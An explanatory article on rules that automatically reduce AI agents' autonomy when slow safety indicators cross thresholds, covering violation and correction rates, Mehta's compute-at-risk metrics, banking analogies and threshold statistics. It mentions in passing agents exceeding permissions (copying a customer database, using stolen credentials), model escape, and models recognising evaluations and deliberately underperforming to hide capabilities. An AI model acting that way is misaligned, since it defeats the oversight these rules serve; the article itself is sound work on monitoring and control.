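# Rules that reduce an AI system's autonomy when slow safety indicators cross a threshold

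## What these rules are and why anyone would use slow indicators

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and calling other software. Whoever runs an agent has to decide how much it may do without a person's approval. Several researchers have proposed making part of that decision automatic, and the safety frameworks of the large AI laboratories contain related ideas. Under such a rule, a company picks a safety measure, tracks it over time, and states in writing beforehand that its agents will have less autonomy when the measure crosses a fixed threshold.

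An AI system's autonomy is separate from its skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make about how far an agent acts without its user. An agent with excellent benchmark scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns the choice to the organisation that deploys the agent, based on how much accountability the organisation will accept. Reversibility matters a good deal to this choice, because engineers can undo a bad commit to a code repository but not a bad command to a chemical plant.

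An *autonomy level* is what a system may do without human approval. It covers the system's tools, permissions, reach and how long it may work unsupervised. A coding agent might be allowed to edit files and run tests for eight hours, but need a person's approval to merge its changes into the shared code. Because the level only sets what the system is allowed to do, a company can lower it in an afternoon without retraining anything.

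### The parts of a rule, in an invented company

A hypothetical company's internal agents run 10,000 tasks a week. Its reviewers normally find 2 serious permission violations a week, such as an agent opening a customer database without permission or using an employee's credentials to get around a block.

The company wants a *slow indicator*, a safety measure built from accumulated evidence and updated over weeks or months. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, lists two candidates: the policy violation rate (how often an agent breaks policy) and the human intervention rate. The company chooses the first and counts the serious violations found in the last four weeks. Those four weeks are the *trailing window*, the most recent period or number of tasks that the indicator covers. Each Monday the company adds the newest week to the count and drops the oldest. The total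 is normally about 8 violations in 40,000 tasks.

The company next sets a *threshold*, the value at which it must act. Suppose it chooses 16, double the normal count. Tracking the count doesn't restrict the agents by itself, so the company also writes down what happens at 16. The agents may go on editing code and running tests, but a person must now approve every merge. This is a *throttle*, which lowers the autonomy level by a set step and leaves the system running. The indicator, threshold and action together make a *trigger*. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition for giving agents more freedom in the first place, requiring each aspect of safety to have a measurable signal, a control action specified beforehand, and a named owner to whom problems go.

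Now suppose the agents get worse and violations double to 4 a week. The four-week count climbs each week, from 8 to 10, 12, 14 and finally 16. If engineers need another week to withdraw the merge permission, the *lag*, which is the time between the change in the real risk and the reduced autonomy taking effect, is five weeks.

The rule can also be wrong. A *false alarm* occurs when the trigger fires although the risk has not risen, for example when bad luck alone brings 16 violations in a month. A *missed event* occurs when something dangerous happens but the indicator never crosses its threshold. For example, an agent might copy the whole customer database to an outside server, which only raises the count of violations from 8 to 9.

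A trigger differs from a *gate*, which is a check that an agent must pass before it receives autonomy. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents claim and do, contains both. It has five levels, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys within a policy. Its gate grants an agent a level for a class of tasks once the agent's test results meet that level's requirements. Its trigger automatically demotes the agent if later tests or evidence from real use push a metric past its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

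### Measurements, events and prices

The invented company's rule depends on accumulated measurements. A close relative in the AI literature comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, who give an agent a separate autonomy tier for each skill. They take a window $W$ of consecutive outputs and compute the share that a human had to correct:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

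Here $c(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ needed a correction and 0 if it did not. When $\rho(W)$ exceeds a fixed demotion rate, the agent automatically drops a tier on that skill. With a window of 200 outputs and a demotion rate of 5% (illustrative figures), the eleventh correction would trigger a demotion. Regaining the tier requires fresh evidence and a recorded human authorisation. The design is clear, but the evidence for it is limited. The pilot tested whether the system could recover lost output quality, not whether demotion happens at the right time. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge.

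Other triggers react to a single event. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes one for self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan and run experiments. A system moves to a higher autonomy level only after a long incident-free record, typically hundreds of operations, but one safety incident or constraint violation sends it back down. It cannot move up again until people have analysed the root cause and verified a fix. Such a rule acts fast because it doesn't wait for a measurement window to fill, but it triggers too often where violations are common. If the invented company restricted its agents after any serious violation, and violations arrived independently at 2 a week, about six weeks in seven would contain at least one. The agents would hardly ever be at their normal level, and nobody could tell from the restriction whether risk had changed.

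Finally, a trigger can depend on a price or a forecast. People in finance have tried to design such triggers for contingent capital, which is bank debt that must turn into shares when the value of the bank's equity falls below a set line. Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, showed that a rule of this kind does not in general produce a single equilibrium price, which leaves room for manipulation. The problem is that the share price determines whether the debt converts, but also depends on whether investors expect it to convert. Suppose the line is 10 per share, and a share is worth 12 if the debt stays debt and 8 if conversion dilutes the shareholders. Investors will pay 12 if they expect no conversion and 8 if they expect it, and either price makes their expectation come true.

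Forecasts of AI incidents would have a version of the same problem. Suppose a company reduces its agents' permissions whenever forecasters put the chance of a serious breach next month above 5%, and the true chance is 10% with full permissions and 2% with reduced ones. A forecast of 10% causes the company to reduce permissions, which lowers the chance to 2%, while a forecast of 2% leaves full permissions in place and the chance at 10%, so no published forecast can be correct. There are also few market prices to use as indicators. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that no market continuously reprices the risk a laboratory carries, as counterparties do for a bank.

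### Where "fundamentals-based" comes from

In finance, fundamentals are the underlying conditions, such as debts, incomes and earnings, that a market price is supposed to reflect but sometimes doesn't. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses the word this way in its guidance *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026). The guidance warns regulators against relying purely on credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders demand from riskier borrowers, because spreads can move for reasons "not related to fundamentals". In this sense, a *fundamentals-based trigger* is one that depends on measured underlying conditions rather than market prices, forecasts or a single alarming event. No AI laboratory appears to use the phrase. Applying it to Weber and Taneja's correction rate, or to a count of permission violations, borrows it from finance.

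The best-developed model for such a rule is the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses. When lending in a country grows excessively, its regulator can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of their assets weighted by risk, and can release the requirement when trouble arrives. The common reference point for this decision is the credit-to-GDP gap, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives the calculation. The regulator divides all credit to households and non-financial firms by GDP, then subtracts the ratio's own long-term trend:

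$$\text{GAP}_t = \frac{\text{CREDIT}_t}{\text{GDP}_t}\times 100 - \text{TREND}_t$$

The trend comes from a heavily smoothed statistical filter that uses only the data available at the time, so it moves slowly. The gap then translates into a suggested buffer:

$$\text{buffer}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{GAP}_t \le 2 \\ 2.5 \times \dfrac{\text{GAP}_t - 2}{8} & 2 < \text{GAP}_t < 10 \\ 2.5 & \text{GAP}_t \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

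If credit stands at 156% of GDP and the trend at 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer 1.25%.

The Committee could have used property or share prices instead. These rose above trend before crises, but they fell back towards it well before the strains emerged, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) examined more than 40 banking crises in 36 countries and found that the gap began rising as early as three or four years beforehand, with few false warnings. The paper also calculated how much capital a sample loan portfolio would have required if default probabilities derived from market prices had set the amount. The requirement would have reached its all-time low just before the crisis of 2007.

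Regulators still do not decide by the gap alone. The Committee expects them to apply judgement, and *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) describes the gap as information for their decisions rather than a binding rule. In the paper's tests, the gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis, but households' and firms' debt payments relative to income did better closer to the crisis. The gap is also a poor indicator of when a crisis has begun, since credit often keeps growing as banks run into difficulty. Credit spreads show this better, though they are very noisy.

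Two differences matter when applying the model to AI. The first is timing. Regulators announce a higher buffer up to 12 months ahead because banks need time to raise capital, but they cut it immediately. Limits on AI agents need to work the other way, tightening quickly and loosening slowly. There is no technical obstacle to tightening them quickly, since withdrawing a permission takes minutes.

The other, more awkward difference is that the credit gap tracks danger building up before losses occur, whereas a violation count tracks things that have already gone wrong. The count is therefore more like bank losses, which the Committee considered and found inadequate because an absence of losses in good times didn't show how recklessly banks were behaving. A company that relies on violation counts is assuming that small violations become more common before large ones occur. That may well be true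 of AI agents, but the banking evidence doesn't establish it. Mehta's proposal for the whole AI sector is closer to the credit gap because it tracks how fast capability, autonomy and reach are growing.

### The case for waiting

The main reason to use an indicator that takes weeks to move is that a faster one fluctuates more by chance. If the invented company's violations arrive independently at a steady average of 2 a week, about one week in seven will have 4 or more, at least double the normal number, by chance alone. The chance of a similar doubling over a given four-week window, to 16 or more, is less than 1%. Weber and Taneja chose a rate over a window for this reason, so that ordinary variation in output would not move an agent back and forth between tiers. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis make stability a separate requirement, arguing that people act more decisively on a signal that does not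 keep reversing.

A slow indicator is also harder to manipulate at a single moment. A team can prepare for a test on Friday, but it cannot easily improve the previous four weeks of logs. Mehta makes this argument for trailing measures, and it is sound, but it is weaker for a company than for a banking regulator. No single bank can do much to a whole country's credit-to-GDP ratio, whereas a company bound by a violation count employs the reviewers who produce it. If the company reviews less carefully month after month, the count will fall and stay down.

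An outside auditor who has the logs, the definition of a serious violation and the dates of the window should be able to reproduce the company's number and check whether the system's autonomy was then reduced. Auditors have no similar way to check an executive's feeling that things were under control.

The last argument is that a company can decide how to respond before it is under pressure. Mehta observes that a company can discover a risk without acting on it, and commercial pressure is one obvious reason. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 16 violations when no product is waiting to launch. If the count reaches 16 a week before a launch, managers who want to carry on must openly break or rewrite their own rule, which is harder than putting off a decision nobody had promised to make. They can still do it, and Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy replaced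 the earlier commitments to pause. For a voluntary rule, the main effect of a written trigger may be to make backing out more visible.

Slow indicators also have three weaknesses. The agents keep their full permissions while the evidence accumulates, so a real rise in risk can cause weeks of harm before the throttle takes effect. The indicator may not cross its threshold after a single catastrophic act, or after one that reviewers never find. And a new model may be so much more capable than its predecessor that the predecessor's record is a poor guide to what the new one will do.

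## Choosing and measuring the indicators

A company that wants to write such a trigger has to decide what to count. Several of the candidates come from records of the agents' ordinary work. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives formulas for the violation rate and the intervention rate:

$$\text{ViolationRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \qquad \text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

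$N$ is the number of tasks. $q_i$ is 1 if the agent broke a policy during task $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if a supervisor had to step in, for instance to correct or undo something. The hypothetical company finds 8 serious violations in 40,000 tasks, a violation rate of 0.02%.

Xu also divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the agents took, and this rate can move in the opposite direction from the rate per task. Suppose supervisors intervene once on each of 100 tasks out of 10,000, and each task takes 20 steps. A few months later, tasks take 200 steps, and supervisors intervene once on each of 400 out of 10,000. The rate per task has risen from 1% to 4%, while the rate per step has fallen from 0.05% to 0.02%. The agents have become more reliable at each step, but each task is four times as likely to need an intervention. The rate per task is more relevant to a rule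 about how long agents may work unsupervised.

Weber and Taneja use a correction rate of the same form, with outputs in place of tasks. Other indicators come from tests, such as the robustness score in *Defining AI Agents*. This score is an agent's success rate under altered conditions, such as a changed tool interface, divided by its normal success rate and capped at 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time after the change scores 0.75. The score would rise to 1 if the agent's normal success rate also fell to 60%, so anyone who uses it has to check both success rates.

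The table compares six candidate indicators. The update intervals are suggestions based on where the data come from. In the capability score, $s_i$ is 1 if the model solved test task $i$. The formula for the correction rate comes from Weber and Taneja, and the one for independent testing comes from Mehta's proposal, discussed more fully below.

| Indicator | Formula | Update interval | What a rise suggests | What else could cause it |
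|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum q_i$ | Weekly | Agents break rules more often | Closer review, or a broader definition of a violation |
| Human correction rate | $\frac{1}{\lvert W \rvert}\sum c(x)$ | Weekly, or whenever a window fills | Agents' work has got worse | Reviewers' standards or the type of request changed |
| Intervention rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum h_i$ | Weekly | Agents need rescuing more often | Longer tasks, or more cautious supervisors |
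| Safety evaluation score | $\min\left(\frac{\text{altered success}}{\text{normal success}}, 1\right)$ | Every new model, and on fixed dates | Steadier behaviour (a fall is the warning) | Worse normal performance, or a model that recognises the test |
| Independent testing | $\sum t_j\,\iota_j\,\alpha_j$ | After each round of testing | Less uncertainty about the model | Testers probing the same weakness again |
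| Capability score | $\frac{1}{N}\sum s_i$ | Every new model, and on fixed dates | A failure could do more damage | Better prompts and tools, or test questions in the training data |

### When a rate moves for the wrong reason

The invented company's threshold is a count of 16 violations in four weeks. If its business doubles to 80,000 tasks, agents that behave as before will reach 16. The company may still want the rule to trigger if its aim is to limit total harm, because its customers suffer twice as many violations. But if it wants to know whether its agents have got worse, this is a false alarm, and it should use the rate of violations per task instead.

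The rate can fall just because the agents do more safe work. Suppose the extra 40,000 tasks are all easy documentation work in which violations never happen. The rate falls from 0.02% to 0.01%, and the agents could then commit twice as many violations in the dangerous work before the rate rose above its old level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this by keeping a separate record for each class of action. It also requires the numerator and denominator of each rate to come from the same class of action and the same autonomy level.

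The autonomy level matters because human review changes the result. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when to let agents act without approval, notes that a supervised record measures how often the agent fails under review, whereas the operator needs to know how often it would fail without review. Once the invented company's throttle took effect and people had to approve every merge, they would stop some of the bad ones, and the violation count would fall even if the agents had not improved.

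Reading two indicators together can expose some of these errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* tracks the share of proposals that reviewers approve unchanged and the rate at which engineers later roll changes back. If both are rising, the paper treats that as an argument against giving the agent more autonomy, since reviewers are evidently letting bad work through. On its own, the rise in unchanged approvals would look like growing competence.

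Weber and Taneja write that an agent's measured quality might drop because the agent has got worse, the human expert has changed how they work, or the company has changed its criteria. Only a worse agent calls for a rollback and more frequent review. If the expert's methods have changed, the company has to give the agent new examples to learn from, and if the criteria have changed, it has to recompute the old scores before comparing them with new ones. An automatic demotion takes effect before anyone knows the cause. That seems acceptable because the company can reverse an unnecessary demotion after a few days of investigation, but it makes the number of demotions a poor measure of how often agents get worse.

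The result can also depend on who is judged to be at fault. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in institutions with vulnerable occupants, counts only interventions that the robot's own behaviour made necessary. It allows 0.25 of them per 100 operating hours and requires at least 400 supervised hours before the robot can work more independently. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, so a single disputed judgement about whether a nurse or the robot caused a problem could decide the outcome. *ARC* presents its numbers as governance proposals that nobody has validated empirically.

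### Severity and early signs

A plain count gives an agent that opened one wrong file the same weight as an agent that copied a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures severity as well as frequency, and multiplies the two:

$$\text{risk} = (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

$S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occurred. *Defining AI Agents* sets the severity weights at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and uses a language model as the judge.

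If the invented company's 8 violations were all of medium severity, its risk would be 0.0002 × 0.5, or 0.0001. Four high-severity violations would also give 0.0001. A company with a threshold on the product alone would therefore miss a shift by its agents from frequent moderate violations to rarer serious ones. The scale also stops at 1, so stealing the whole customer database counts only four times as much as a minor lapse. Weighting by severity improves on a plain count, but the result is still a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

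Averages can hide problems in the same way. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, a change in the type of request lowered the average of six quality scores only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving the user a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. A trigger set at an average of 0.90 would not have fired. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats any deterioration in its safety metrics as a separate hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset it.

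Counting smaller failures can give earlier warning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers do this for self-driving cars. The critical claim is that the car will not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim that supports it is that the car keeps a metre away from them. Engineers count how often the car breaks the lesser claim and call this count a *safety performance indicator*. Used this way, it is a leading indicator because it can rise before anyone gets hurt, whereas a count of collisions is a lagging one.

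The invented company could do the same. If its critical claim is that agents never send customer data outside the company, a lesser claim might be that they open the customer database only for tasks that need it. Breaches of the lesser claim are more common, so the company would have more breaches to count, and they happen before any data has left. This partly answers the objection that violation counts, like bank losses, only record damage already done. The approach works only if agents that steal data usually make unnecessary database visits first. A car cannot hit someone without first coming within a metre of them, but an agent with a legitimate reason to open the database could send the data out on its first visit.

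Bloomfield and Rushby also compare the indicator for one car with the indicator for the whole fleet. Too many breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, and too many across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or in the safety argument. The invented company's single total would not distinguish between these cases. If one team's agent went from no violations to 4 in four weeks, the total would rise from 8 to 12 and the trigger would not fire, even though that agent needs attention.

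### Pairing the hazard with the safeguards

The violation rate reflects how well the agents and their safeguards are working, but not how much damage the agents could do when the safeguards fail. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) distinguishes the two with terms borrowed from other industries. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the size of the hazard, most importantly the model's capabilities. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work.

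The framework starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally a regulator would set this tolerance, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures. The developer then sets paired thresholds, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

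In the paper's fictional example, the risk indicator is a model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If the model reaches 60%, the developer must maintain security level 3, a standard for how hard the model is to steal, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must stop development until it can.

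The same logic applies to the invented company's rule. Suppose its managers will accept expected losses of $160,000 every four weeks, and a serious violation costs $10,000 on average. They can then tolerate 16 violations. If the company adopts a more capable model with wider access, and the average violation then costs $20,000, the tolerable number falls to 8, which is how many the company has in an ordinary month. The new model could keep its permissions only if better safeguards reduced the number of violations.

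In this vocabulary, the violation count is a control indicator. Campos and colleagues give a similar example, the number of interactions per month in which users get a model to break its restrictions. They also want control indicators for containment, meaning how hard it is for someone to steal the model or for the model to escape, and for what they call assurance processes, which would give positive evidence that a dangerously capable model will not cause harm. They concede that no such process offering strong guarantees existed for language models in early 2025.

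The weak point is the link between the score and the damage. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to set the risk threshold. A developer might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company. The developer would then build a benchmark from such tasks, so that its scores corresponded to real-world risk. They acknowledge that quantifying such links remains difficult with current methods, and the 60% and the 1% in their example are not based on data. Pairing the two thresholds is still useful without exact numbers, because the company then has to reconsider its violation threshold whenever it adopts a more capable model.

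Both indicators need regular updates. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat capability tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. They also want testing to continue after release, since new tools can make a finished model more capable. For the control indicator, a company can test a safeguard directly, without waiting for violations. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems throughout their use, requires the operator to escalate the matter if a safeguard that the safety argument relies on fails a retest, and to stop the system if nothing else would prevent the harm. It also requires escalation when reviewers have more signals than they can examine, because a violation rate is unreliable if half the logs have not been reviewed.

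### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta combines the size of the hazard, the amount of testing and the quality of the model's behaviour in one proposal. It covers systems that AI laboratories use internally, for research, testing and production. The hazard measure is *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR), an estimate of how far the damage would spread if a model turned out to pursue the wrong goals:

$$\text{ECAR}(m) = C(m)\cdot A(m)\cdot R(m)$$

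$C$ is the effective compute used to train model $m$, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect. Both range from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a sealed test environment has a reach near 0 and therefore a very low ECAR. Because engineers could quickly connect such a model to other systems, Mehta sets a minimum $R$ for highly capable models and requires a new score whenever a model's reach changes.

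An $A$ of 1 represents the most autonomous system observed in the sector so far, and an $R$ of 1 represents the most widely deployed one. Mehta considers this appropriate for a sector-wide measure because the scale moves with the sector. It would be a drawback for a company's own trigger. If a competitor built an agent 25% more autonomous than any before it, a model's $A$ would drop from 0.70 to 0.56 and its ECAR would fall by a fifth, although the model itself had not changed.

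The testing measure, *Cumulative Red-Team Hours*, adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

$$\text{CRTH}(m) = \sum_j t_j\,\iota_j\,\alpha_j$$

For each group of testers $j$, $t_j$ is the number of hours spent testing, $\iota_j$ is a weight for independence from the laboratory, and $\alpha_j$ is a weight for access. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can inspect the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those who can query it at a high rate, and 0.2 for those with ordinary query access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. He also wants to discount hours spent on weaknesses that other testers have already explored. The total for any one model can only go up, so it cannot show that the model has become more dangerous. It works as a minimum that each new model must reach, starting from zero.

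The *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS) measures behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses tools with restraint, both when testers try to provoke it and during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta gives no formula for combining these, so the ARS is the least specified of the three indicators.

### Model X

Mehta works through a hypothetical case called Model X, a research agent that about 400 researchers use inside one laboratory. Its training took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It has many tools, a lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code, so Mehta puts its autonomy at 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, higher than its small number of users would suggest, because it writes to a pipeline whose code goes on to production systems. The best estimate is therefore:

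$$3\times10^{26} \times 0.70 \times 0.15 = 3.15\times10^{25}$$

Mehta's strictest tier starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$, so on this estimate Model X would not be in it. But the laboratory has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the estimates come with ranges, 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. The rule uses the upper end of each:

$$3\times10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 6.4\times10^{25}$$

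This puts Model X in the strictest tier. Mehta's principle is that hiding information should count against a laboratory, so one that discloses less gets wider ranges and a higher score. This is a good principle because it gives the laboratory a reason to volunteer what it knows. But disclosing the tools would not be enough to move Model X out of the strictest tier. With autonomy settled at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the result is $5.25 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold. The laboratory would also have to show that the agent's reach was below about 0.24.

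The testing record has a similar gap between the raw and the weighted figures:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours. Model X is 412 short, although the laboratory's own team has spent 1,200 hours testing it. The laboratory could make up the difference with about 840 more hours from the contractors or about 1,370 from its own staff. Testing by insiders can still meet the minimum, but it takes more hours because the weights count each one for less.

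Model X scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. It consistently refuses fixed adversarial prompts, but its behaviour gets worse in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions.

Together, these results trigger a throttle. Model X may send data only to approved destinations and loses write access to the code pipeline until an independent audit. The laboratory may not give it more users or tools, and independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier. Low testing hours and low robustness tighten the controls independently, so the laboratory gains nothing by leaving the model untested. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta reports no experiments. The example shows that the calculation can be done, but gives no reason to think that $5 \times 10^{25}$ is the right threshold.

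For the sector as a whole, Mehta proposes a *Capability Surge Index*, based on how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has been growing. Its role is similar to that of the credit-to-GDP gap in banking. A public body would have to respond to the index openly but could use its own judgement. The relative scales are a problem here too, because if every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous at the same time, each would keep its old value of $A$ and the combined ECAR would not reflect the change. The index also uses the results of dangerous-capability tests and the rate of improvement on agent benchmarks. These faster inputs might reflect the change, but Mehta does not say how much weight they should have.

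### Manipulation and the charge of false rigour

Once a company's permissions depend on a number, its staff have a reason to improve the number without reducing the risk. The invented company could split each task into five, which would cut its violation rate per task by up to four fifths. It could also reclassify some serious violations as minor. Mehta regards such gaming as the most structurally important way his proposal could fail, and looks to banking for remedies. Regulators let banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and banks chose assumptions that made the assets look safer. Under the current international rules, a bank must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $40 billion, the bank has to count $72.5 billion.

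Mehta adapts this in three ways. Standard tables would set out how to choose $A$ and $R$, so that any trained evaluator would get the same values. Laboratories would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, which would make any large difference obvious. Outside auditors would have the right to check the inputs, with penalties for serious misreporting. An auditor checking a violation rate would need fixed definitions of both a task and a serious violation. A laboratory could then split tasks only by visibly changing the definition.

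These remedies deal with manipulation by people, but Mehta also cites evidence that some models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform worse on it. Such a model could hide a dangerous capability even from honest evaluators who followed every table correctly, and publishing two scores would not help if both relied on the same test. Indicators from ordinary work are less vulnerable to this, which is a reason to use them alongside test scores.

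Mehta raises a more basic objection to his own proposal. His metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too quickly for bank-style supervision, and the US agency he has in mind is currently disinclined to enforce anything. The ratios and tiers could therefore look rigorous and give false assurance. He replies that he is borrowing the function of bank regulation without its exact form, and that the metrics are unfinished. Pilot exercises are meant to calibrate them and show where they are wrong. In the meantime, he argues, the metrics require laboratories to write down an estimate, connect it to specific controls and submit it to regular outside review.

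That is a fair defence of trying the metrics out, but a less convincing one of tying permissions to them. The exercises Mehta describes would simulate events such as an insider stealing data through a laboratory's agent, and would measure how quickly people assessed the report, whether they adopted the countermeasures, how long the breach lasted and how well they disclosed it. The results would show how well people respond to a warning, not whether models with a high ECAR do more damage than models with a low one. Testing that would require comparing the scores with a record of real incidents.

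## Setting the threshold and the window

The invented company chose a threshold of 16 because it was double the normal four-week count of 8. Doubling sounds sensible, but it doesn't tell the managers how often the throttle will take effect for no reason. They can calculate this if violations arrive independently at a steady average rate, because the count then follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of $\lambda = 8$, the chance that luck alone brings the count to a threshold $c$ is:

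$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}$$

The managers can therefore set the threshold by deciding how often they will accept a false alarm. If they accept one at no more than 2% of Monday checks, the lowest threshold they can use is 15, where the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7%.

| Threshold | False alarm at any one check | Over the threshold one week after the rate triples | Over the threshold two weeks after |
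|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.4% | 42% | 81% |
| 14 | 3.4% | 32% | 73% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 23% | 63% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 16% | 53% |

The last two columns assume that the true rate triples, from 2 violations a week to 6, just after a Monday check. A week later, the window contains three weeks at the old rate and one at the new rate, so the expected count is 12. After two weeks, it is 16. Lowering the threshold from 16 to 15 doubles the false alarms, but the chance of detecting the tripling at the second check rises from 53% to 63%.

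Each Monday check has a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. Consecutive windows share three of their four weeks, so a bad week counts toward four checks in a row, and false alarms come in runs. After one false alarm, the chance that the next Monday's count is also 15 or more is 39%. The company should expect about 0.9 false alarms a year, the same as if the checks were independent, but a new run starts only about every 94 weeks, compared with every 59 for independent checks.

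Weber and Taneja use non-overlapping windows when deciding whether to promote an agent, but allow rolling windows for monitoring. This makes sense because two good results from overlapping windows rest partly on the same data. The written rule should also state how often the company checks, because a count checked daily has more chances to cross the threshold than the same count checked less often. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a machine-readable format for such rules, with fields for detectors, thresholds and the number of days between reviews. Each card has a version number, so an auditor can see when someone has changed a threshold.

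### Longer and shorter windows

The same 2% tolerance gives a different threshold for each window length. In the table below, a new false alarm means the count reaches the threshold after being below it the week before. The last two columns give the first weekly check by which an alarm is more likely than not.

| Window | Normal count | Threshold | False alarm at any one check | Average time between new false alarms | Rate triples | Rate doubles |
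|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 61 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 15 | 1.7% | 94 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 24 | 36 | 1.3% | 197 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

These delays are purely statistical. They assume that reviewers find every violation in the week it happens, and that engineers withdraw permissions immediately.

Although its data are noisy, the one-week window detects a tripling of the rate first, but it gives about 50% more false alarms than the four-week window. It is worse at detecting a small, lasting rise. If the rate rises by half, to 3 a week, a one-week count has only an 8% chance of reaching its threshold in any given week. Once the longer windows have filled with weeks at the new rate, the chance at each check is 23% for the four-week window and about 52% for the twelve-week one. A company should therefore use a short window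 if it mainly fears sudden large changes and a long one if it fears gradual decline, though most companies would fear both.

### Requiring several bad readings in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is a *persistence rule*, which requires the indicator to stay over its threshold for several checks. Suppose the company acts only after two consecutive counts of 15 or more. The chance of a false alarm at a given check then drops from 1.7% to 0.67%. It would drop to 0.03% if the readings were independent, but their windows overlap. The rule removes about three fifths of the false alarms and adds at least a week of delay. The company could require two separate four-week windows instead, but then the second reading would arrive a month after the first.

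Software engineers have long experience with rules that act only after readings have stayed bad for a set time, and Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its guidance on running reliable services, advises against them. One reason is that the wait is the same however bad the problem is. If an alert needs a full hour of bad readings, a total outage takes as long to trigger it as a slight rise in errors. The other reason is that a single good reading resets the timer. In Google's example, a service fails completely for 5 minutes in every 10, and an alert that requires 10 consecutive bad minutes never fires.

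The invented company could have the same problem with weekly counts. If its rule required two weeks in a row with 6 or more violations, a sequence of 7, 1, 7, 1 would never trigger it, even though the average had doubled to 4. Persistence is more useful for deciding how far to restrict the system than for deciding whether to act. Dai and colleagues propose that a breach of a hard threshold should immediately narrow what the system may do, a persistent breach should return it to a conservative policy, and sustained high risk should require human authorisation before the system commits to anything.

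### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A trailing window gives a violation full weight for four weeks and then none. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses a running total instead of a fixed window. The total measures the evidence that the violation rate has risen, and it returns to zero when later data cancel that evidence.

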